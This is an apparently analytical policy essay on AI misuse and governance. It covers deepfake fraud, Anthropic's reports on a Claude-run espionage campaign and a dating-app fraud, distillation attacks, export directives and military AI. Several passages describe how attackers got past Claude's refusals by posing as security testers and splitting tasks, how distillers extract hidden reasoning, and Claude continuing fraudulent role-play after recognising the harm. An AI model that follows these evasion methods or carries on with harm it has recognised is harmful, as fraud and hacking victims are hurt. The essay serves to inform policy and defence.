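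Payment firms have had more influence than the law. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor, and in the same month it banned models of real people. But *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (404 Media, 2025) reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Pressure on one host sends some users to another, so a duty on all large hosts would achieve more. Lawful businesses also have reason to fear censorship by payment firms, since a company that loses its card processor has little chance to appeal.

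### Labels and detection

A provenance label records where a picture or recording came from. One kind is signed information attached to the file, and another is a watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that software can detect. The EU AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic media so that machines can recognise it.

Labels can help honest users show that something is authentic, but they are a weak defence against deception, because a screenshot discards the attached information and someone running an open model can switch the watermark off. Platforms also often ignore labels. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. A label does even less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is humiliated whether or not viewers believe it.

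Without a label, software has to judge from the content itself. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested open detectors on fakes that people had shared online in 2024. A standard measure of their accuracy was 45% to 50% lower than on older academic test sets. Even a good detector causes problems when fakes are rare. If 1% of uploads are fake and the detector is right 95% of the time, about five out of every six uploads it flags will be real, and a platform that automatically removes flagged uploads would delete them too.

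### Stopping the payment

People can often prevent fraud without recognising the fake. A company can require staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number already on file, never one supplied in the message. A cloned voice can't easily get past that check, because the employee calls the real person. Families can agree on a code word for the same purpose.

Banks can also stop money after a victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to an account identified through an earlier fraud. The receiving bank alerted the city's bank, which checked the instructions, found they were false and recalled the money. The FBI doesn't say how many of these frauds involved AI, but banks can freeze a payment in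 the same way whether or not AI was used.

Confirmation calls help much less with investment fraud, where most of the AI-related losses occur, because the victim wants to make the payment. About 74% of AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover once it has left an exchange. The FBI has had some success contacting victims while the fraud is still going on. In 2025 it reached 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being cheated, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million.

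## What limits misuse of closed models after lawful training?

A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, as xAI eventually did with Grok. This control is the main limit on misuse of closed models, because training rules do little once customers have access. Even if a developer evaluates its model, publishes a safety framework and reports to every regulator that asks, one of its millions of customers can still use the model to steal from a company.

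Harmful requests to a closed model run on the developer's own chips, alongside ordinary requests, and take little computing power. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud in which the company's model, Claude, sent about 2.36 million messages to users of fake dating apps in two weeks. If each message took 2,000 tokens and the model was as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the operation needed about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. About 34 A100 chips could do that in the same two weeks at 30% of their peak speed. In a record of computing power, this would look like the usage of a busy customer service department. A compute threshold won't reveal such misuse, but a law that uses one can still require the largest developers to watch for it.

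### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored group that had built a scaffold around its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

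People chose the targets. Groups of Claude agents then worked on several of them at once, looking for weaknesses, breaking in, and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the main steps, such as starting the break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and an operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

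Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but the operators said they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The scale of the campaign eventually revealed it, since at its peak the group made several requests a second, far more than a person could. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its detection of hacking.

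Claude was not very reliable when used for spying, so the operators had to check everything. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its supposed discoveries were already public.

Anthropic based the figure of 80% to 90% on the number, speed and pattern of requests, so it measures Claude's share of the activity, not how much harder the campaign would have been without Claude. People made the most important decisions and built the software that coordinated the agents. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would let outsiders check its account. Its 2026 report includes such traces for some cases.

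### Newer cases

The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. When security software recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents reworked it. This worries Anthropic because defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools.

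Other cases involved ordinary criminals. Anthropic suspects that several belonged to the network around ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In several break-ins, these criminals also stole the victims' keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so to the AI company the requests would have appeared to come from an existing customer.

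The dating apps showed users about three AI personas for every real person. The operators hired people for video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it continued the role-play. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app.

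Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used Claude for work that included software for suppressing Taiwan's air defences.

Anthropic concludes that the approach it saw in the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every type of attacker it investigates, including individuals, and the cases support this. Anthropic estimates that a year earlier, attacking so many victims at once would have taken many skilled people.

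### How much these reports prove

Reports like these don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, and it can only describe misuse it detected. It also sees only what happens on its own service. The dating-app operators used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no single developer could see the whole fraud.

The added harm from AI is also hard to establish. Anthropic judges it by how much faster, larger or deeper an attack became, but nobody knows what the attackers would have done without Claude. Some might have used an open-weight model instead.

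Developers also have their own interests, since they compete with some of the companies they accuse and sell AI for security work. In September 2026 OpenAI linked part of a campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. Most of the evidence is in private logs, and releasing it could expose customers or help attackers, so outsiders have to take much of what developers say on trust.

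### Monitoring, classifiers and bans

Developers decide what to block using classifiers, which are models that read requests or answers and flag prohibited uses. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would probably have missed much of the espionage campaign and the dating fraud. To find such operations, a company must look across many requests and accounts for signs such as impossibly fast activity or a shared hidden network connection.

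There is some evidence that classifiers work, though they can divert misuse to other models. The Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the open GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

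Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with Fable or its restricted sister model, Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only part of the period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. By June, none had found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

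A banned user can open another account. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by people affiliated with Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group of accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It also makes some users prove their identity, for instance when it suspects that they are reselling access or connecting from Russia. These checks make fake accounts harder to use, but they don't stop someone using a key stolen from a real customer.

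Safeguards also block lawful work. Many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. A security professional looking for a flaw may ask the same question as a criminal, and a classifier can't always distinguish between them.

### Access for vetted users

One way to limit misuse is to vet users and give only approved ones access to a model's full abilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak do this for organisations that defend software and computer systems. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 announcement titled "Daybreak for Frontline Defenders". Such programmes give defenders a head start in the months before a dangerous ability spreads, the critical period in Heim and Pilz's account.

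The best evidence that restricting access works comes from attempts to copy models. Since February 2026, Anthropic has caught seven Chinese developers copying its public models, but it has seen no attempts on Mythos, which the general public can't use. This is probably because nobody can open thousands of fake accounts for a service that approves each customer. An approved organisation could still have a dishonest employee or lose its passwords.

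Vetting also favours well-known organisations. A small hospital with old software may need the help more than a bank, but it's less likely to apply or to have staff who can use the model. The head start lasts only until a public or open-weight model catches up.

### The US government restricts Fable and Mythos

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The restriction applied both inside and outside the United States, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls on an AI model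 instead of the chips used to train it.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The department ended the restriction after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

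Controls on access can work much faster than controls on chips. This directive took two finished models out of use within hours, while export rules for chips may slow the development of a future model. That speed would have been valuable if attackers had been using one of the two models to break into power stations.

In this case, however, the reasons for acting looked weak. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is only the company's account, but the government gave no public account of its own. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the restriction ended without an explanation.

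The directive's legal basis is also uncertain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it as a licence requirement for exporting the models to any foreign person. But customers of a hosted service receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's machines, so it's arguable whether anything has been exported.

Graylin and Rosenwasser object that such directives hurt the country that issues them. They say up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals can lock many engineers out of their own company's model. They also argue that customers who lose access overnight will choose open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones, that no government can switch off. As evidence, they cite Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 the next day, which the company advertised as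 offering borderless access.

The loss of trust is a serious concern, but this evidence for it is thin. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 long before 12 June, so the directive can have affected only its release timing and advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They report that Chinese open models made up under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the directive, and low prices could explain much of the growth.

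### The unpublished review framework

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It provides for a voluntary review of a new model's hacking ability in the 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing of models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Officials had until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews.

Such a review, unlike a count of FLOP, can cover a model that gained its hacking skills from fine-tuning or better data. But a single review before release will miss later gains from new scaffolds and extra inference, and the government learns nothing from it about individual customers.

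By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it covers only closed models, which are easier to control, an American company could still publish the weights of an equally capable model without any review, and users could then remove its safeguards.

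Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The term is understandable because a company can in theory decline a voluntary review but has known since 12 June that the government can make it withdraw a model within hours. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Secrecy may be justified for the test questions, since developers could train their models on them. It is much harder to justify for the rules that determine which models need a review and what happens if one fails. If those rules are secret, a company can't plan a release, and the public can't tell whether the government treats competitors equally. Graylin and Rosenwasser want more regulation at home, and note that China has long required security assessments before any public release. But they object to cutting off foreign users from a model already on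 the market.

### Copying a model through its own service

A customer can also use a closed model to train another one. This process, called distillation, transfers abilities but not the weights or the safeguards around the service. If the new model is open-weight, anyone can then use those abilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. By September, Anthropic's count was far higher. The table gives Anthropic's minimum figures for five companies, with averages because the periods differ.

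| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that, besides collecting training data from Claude, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to it and presented the answers as their own models' work. The customers didn't know, and some of their requests contained passwords and confidential documents.

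Compute records would reveal little of this. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and the model was the size of Llama 3.1 405B, generating them took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fortieth of the European threshold. The European Commission's guidelines would count that compute towards Alibaba's new model, but it would barely change the total. Export controls on chips for China had no effect on this work because the chips belonged to Anthropic or its suppliers. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. Distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from computing power they can't buy.

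### Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences

People who distil a model especially want its reasoning, the working it writes before it answers. Anthropic tested how much the reasoning helps by training models on that of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full text scored 80.4% on a test of real programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article. Summaries are therefore worse training material, but a model trained on them can still program fairly well. Without the model's score before distillation, we can't tell how much of the benefit the summaries removed.

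In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company shows less of its models' reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and limits how customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Since 24 September it has charged for most blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

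Anthropic calls this early evidence, which seems right because the company can count only the extraction it recognises. An unnoticed new method would look like success. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean tens of thousands of mistakes per 100 million ordinary requests. Anthropic also acknowledges on its support pages that some lawful developers have to change their software.

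OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. An average like this can hide a single technique that works nearly every time. Anthropic caught one company trying over 12,000 techniques and then using the successful ones on a larger scale. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 24 of 12,000 attempts would succeed. The defence therefore also depends on detecting the search and banning the accounts before the search finishes.

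O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise their agents, since it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Withholding the reasoning does reduce safety. The developer can still monitor the full text, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

Companies have a financial reason not to block distillers, who are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them. A company that needs the income more may be less strict, and Zhipu's change of target suggests that distillers would soon find it. If every major company adopted similar defences, Zhipu would have fewer companies to target.

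### The case that distillation is normal and lawful

Distillation is a standard method, as Anthropic itself says, and developers regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most of it is rather benign, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Distillation also improves some abilities much more than others. TechInformed reports that American companies distil competitors' models too, and cites RAND's Austin Horng-En Wang, who suggests that Anthropic may have made its accusations to build a case for stricter chip controls.

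Critics also see some hypocrisy, since AI companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

These are good reasons not to treat distillation as theft in general. But Anthropic's complaint is mostly about stolen credit cards, stolen keys and false identities, and using those is illegal whatever a company does with the answers. Breaking a company's terms of service is a less serious matter that courts may have to settle.

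The safety problem doesn't depend on whether the training was lawful. SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, and a model trained on purchased transcripts is no safer than one trained on stolen ones. Anthropic's research suggests that distillation can add dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking only the dangerous requests isn't enough to prevent this. Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample because it was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, but that was before Moonshot trained it further.

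Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies' statement nor Anthropic's figures show how important distillation is to the whole industry. If it explains a large part of China's progress, chip controls will achieve much less unless American companies also protect their models' outputs.

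## Do compute rules reach governments and armed forces?

Governments that regulate AI companies mostly exempt their own armed forces and intelligence services from the rules. Ending these exemptions would subject some military AI to compute thresholds, but not the software that steers a cheap drone into a tank, because that software runs on a computer a hobbyist could buy.

### Exemptions in law

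Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. But if a police force borrows a military surveillance system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. The exemption covers AI systems, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to general-purpose models, so a company that sells the same large model to banks and defence ministries still has to evaluate it. A ministry that trained its own model and never put it on the market would almost certainly not have to.

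The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not cover "matters relating to national defence." Its parties also don't have to apply it when protecting their national security, although they must still respect international law, including human rights law.

The White House's 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems, which come under separate and partly secret policies. California can regulate the companies that supply the armed forces, but not the armed forces themselves. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that the military uses internally. China's Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

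Export controls are different because they target other countries' governments. One stated purpose of the American chip controls of October 2022 was to slow China's military modernisation. A compute rule can therefore affect a foreign army that needs chips it can't make, smuggle or rent. An army that wants its own frontier model may need such chips, but one that wants better drones rarely does.

### How little computing power a drone needs

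A Ukrainian pilot typically steers a small attack drone (about $500) by watching video from its camera. Jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone takes over. The computer stores the target's appearance, finds the best match in each new video frame, and steers the drone to keep that match centred.

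Target recognition adds a model, trained on labelled pictures, that finds tanks or trucks in the frame. The model can suggest targets to the pilot or, in a more autonomous weapon, choose one.

YOLOv8n, a small and popular model for finding objects in pictures, has 3.2 million parameters and needs 8.7 billion FLOP per image, or 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per second at 30 frames a second. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer for robots that sold for $249 in late 2024, can perform up to 67 trillion simple operations per second, over 200 times as many. Training the model on 100,000 pictures, each shown a hundred times, takes about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than an hour on one A100 at 30% of its peak speed. The European threshold is nearly 40 million times higher than that FLOP total.

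In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that year that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. By that account, one or two guided drones can hit a target that would take eight or nine unguided ones. At Auterion's price, the guided attack would cost $2,000 to $4,000 and the unguided one $4,000 to $4,500, so guidance may save little money, but the saving in trained pilots is much larger. The success rates don't come from controlled trials, and bad weather or camouflage could lower them a lot.

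Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone, which can search for targets by itself, carried an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. Sanctions already prohibited selling such parts to Russia. If a complete ban can't keep these chips out of Russian weapons, a rule that applies only to large amounts of computing would not either.

Frontier large language models are different because companies train them in large data centres and also sell them to civilians, so rules based on a compute threshold can require safety tests before the military gets them. Those rules don't restrict what the military then does with the models. The US armed forces use commercial frontier models on classified networks, including in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

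### What a government can add

Through asset gain, a government can get more out of a model than its developer could. The assets Goemans and colleagues mention include secret data, government expertise in nuclear physics, stealth and advanced propulsion, and special sensors and machinery. A model trained only on public physics may be of little use to a weapons designer, but if it can search decades of classified test results, it may answer questions that no public evaluation would have included. Connecting it to military sensors gives it information that nobody else has, and if it is connected to weapons, its mistakes can kill people.

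Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security agencies to test for such gains, but warn that results from one agency's assets may not apply to another's. The problem is limited to the few organisations that hold such assets.

Governments don't always use models well, either. One US official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform or connect it to an email inbox. For some work, access to secret information may not make up for poor software.

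### Hidden training in military data centres

If the United States and China agreed to ban training above a set amount of compute, each would want proof that the other was complying. Barnett warns that either might refuse to open its military data centres or classified research programmes to inspectors. Even a state that was complying would have secrets to protect, so a refusal wouldn't prove that it was cheating. But its rival couldn't rule out a hidden training run, and might start one of its own as a precaution. States that expected a ban might also stockpile chips, and smuggled chips may leave no records to check.

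The best reply is that large facilities are hard to hide. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 43,000 H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed. Together with cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 60 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Barnett suggests looking for such sites with satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and records from the chip supply chain. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a rival might also notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme.

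These methods can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing. Running an existing model for intelligence analysts would be legal under such an agreement, while training a new one in the same building might not be. The power needed for a hidden training run also falls over time. If training became 10× more efficient each year, the same capability would take about 0.6 megawatts after two years, which many military bases could supply unnoticed.

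There are technical proposals for getting the missing information from the chips. In one design, a chip has to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Barnett wants new chips to include such a mechanism, resist tampering and work only while the mechanism is switched on. This would not cover chips already sold, and China could leave the mechanism out of chips it makes itself. An army may also object to hardware that reports its location.

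Other mechanisms would distinguish training from inference. Barnett says they have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If nobody trusted the mechanisms, both sides could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it, but then neither could use its existing models.

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspecting secret sites. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders might accept the same for AI if they were frightened enough. Inspectors can count missiles and watch them being destroyed, but the weights of a leading open model fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy. Inspections would therefore have to begin before anyone trained the dangerous model.

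### Weapons reviews and national directives

The laws of war apply to weapons regardless of how much computing power they use. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. The United States isn't a party, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policies.

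This duty to review weapons covers a $500 drone as well as a warship, which no compute rule could do. It is hard to judge how well the duty works, because states review their own weapons and rarely publish the results. Many states aren't known to carry out regular reviews. AI also makes a review go out of date faster, since a software update can change which objects a drone attacks.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a special review of certain autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgment has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would add some detail. People would have to be able to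 supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses.

The draft would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It assigns an office to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon wanted to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The new standards would have little effect without enough testers.

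The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. Its leaders are setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The Geneva talks end without a treaty mandate

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states had supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous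 weapons*.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that nearly all the others want. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. By the last night, delegates were discussing an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. At about 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was removed.

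Løvold, who works for a group that favours a treaty, calls the result a victory for Russia and the United States. That seems fair, since the agreed process gives either of them a veto over binding rules. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons. It might still discourage other states from buying these weapons.

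### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can forbid by contract a military use that the law allows. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

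In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February he demanded that Anthropic accept such a clause within three days, that the company refused on 26 February, and that Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

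The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found one designation illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation", and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

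On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

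Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still only predicting a rehearing. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the government's favor.

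The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its army fights. An army also can't depend on software that might refuse an order in battle. But that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic's refusal never prevented. And requiring uses to be "lawful" excludes very little here, since no treaty bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's own directive permits them.

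The restrictions kept Claude out of some uses but didn't prevent those uses. By 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon had moved around 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. He called relying on one model a mistake and wants several suppliers, which will make it easier to replace the next company that objects. Contract limits would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same ones, or if Congress wrote them into law.

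An army doesn't need a contract to use an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce the ban.

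## Which harms come from widespread use rather than from one model?

Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for some military work, and other companies' models did that work instead. The same thing happens in civilian life when competition drives the use of AI, since one company can hold back without changing the result. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls such dangers structural. Most people who worried about AI at the time divided its risks into accidents, where a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Both categories concern the last step before the harm, whereas a structural risk starts earlier, when a technology changes people's incentives or the conditions in which they compete.

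Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of European railways before the First World War. Mobilising an army by train depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and move everything at once. On one account, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a war that many countries entered out of fear, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

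### Why no single model or company is responsible

Suppose AI lets a law firm do the work of ten junior lawyers with six. A firm that keeps all ten has higher costs and may lose clients to firms that keep only six. A regulator could test every model these firms use and find nothing wrong, and changing one firm's behaviour would do little to prevent the job losses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than what set the snow moving.

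Some accidents that look like technical failures also have structural causes. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, investigators found that it had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors'. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want rules and legal liability that apply to all competitors at once. Legislatures and courts can provide these within a country, but no authority can impose them on rival states.

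### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. The argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work in the economy, government and culture.
2. Competition pushes companies and states to use it, and those that hold back fall behind.
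3. Institutions serve people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. As institutions need people less, they serve them less.
5. People can't reverse the change, because losing influence in one area weakens them in the others.

The claim that institutions serve people because they need those people is the most important and the easiest to test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports it with states that live on oil money instead of their citizens' work, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its statement that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on health care and public jobs. Those two are better examples of governments that give citizens little say. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and its government still answers to voters. Good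 institutions can apparently survive when a state needs its citizens' work less, at least while it still needs some of it.

Tom Davidson disputes the economics of this argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned income for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson finds the argument convincing mainly if AI systems don't do what people want or if power passes to a small group of people. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either of these.

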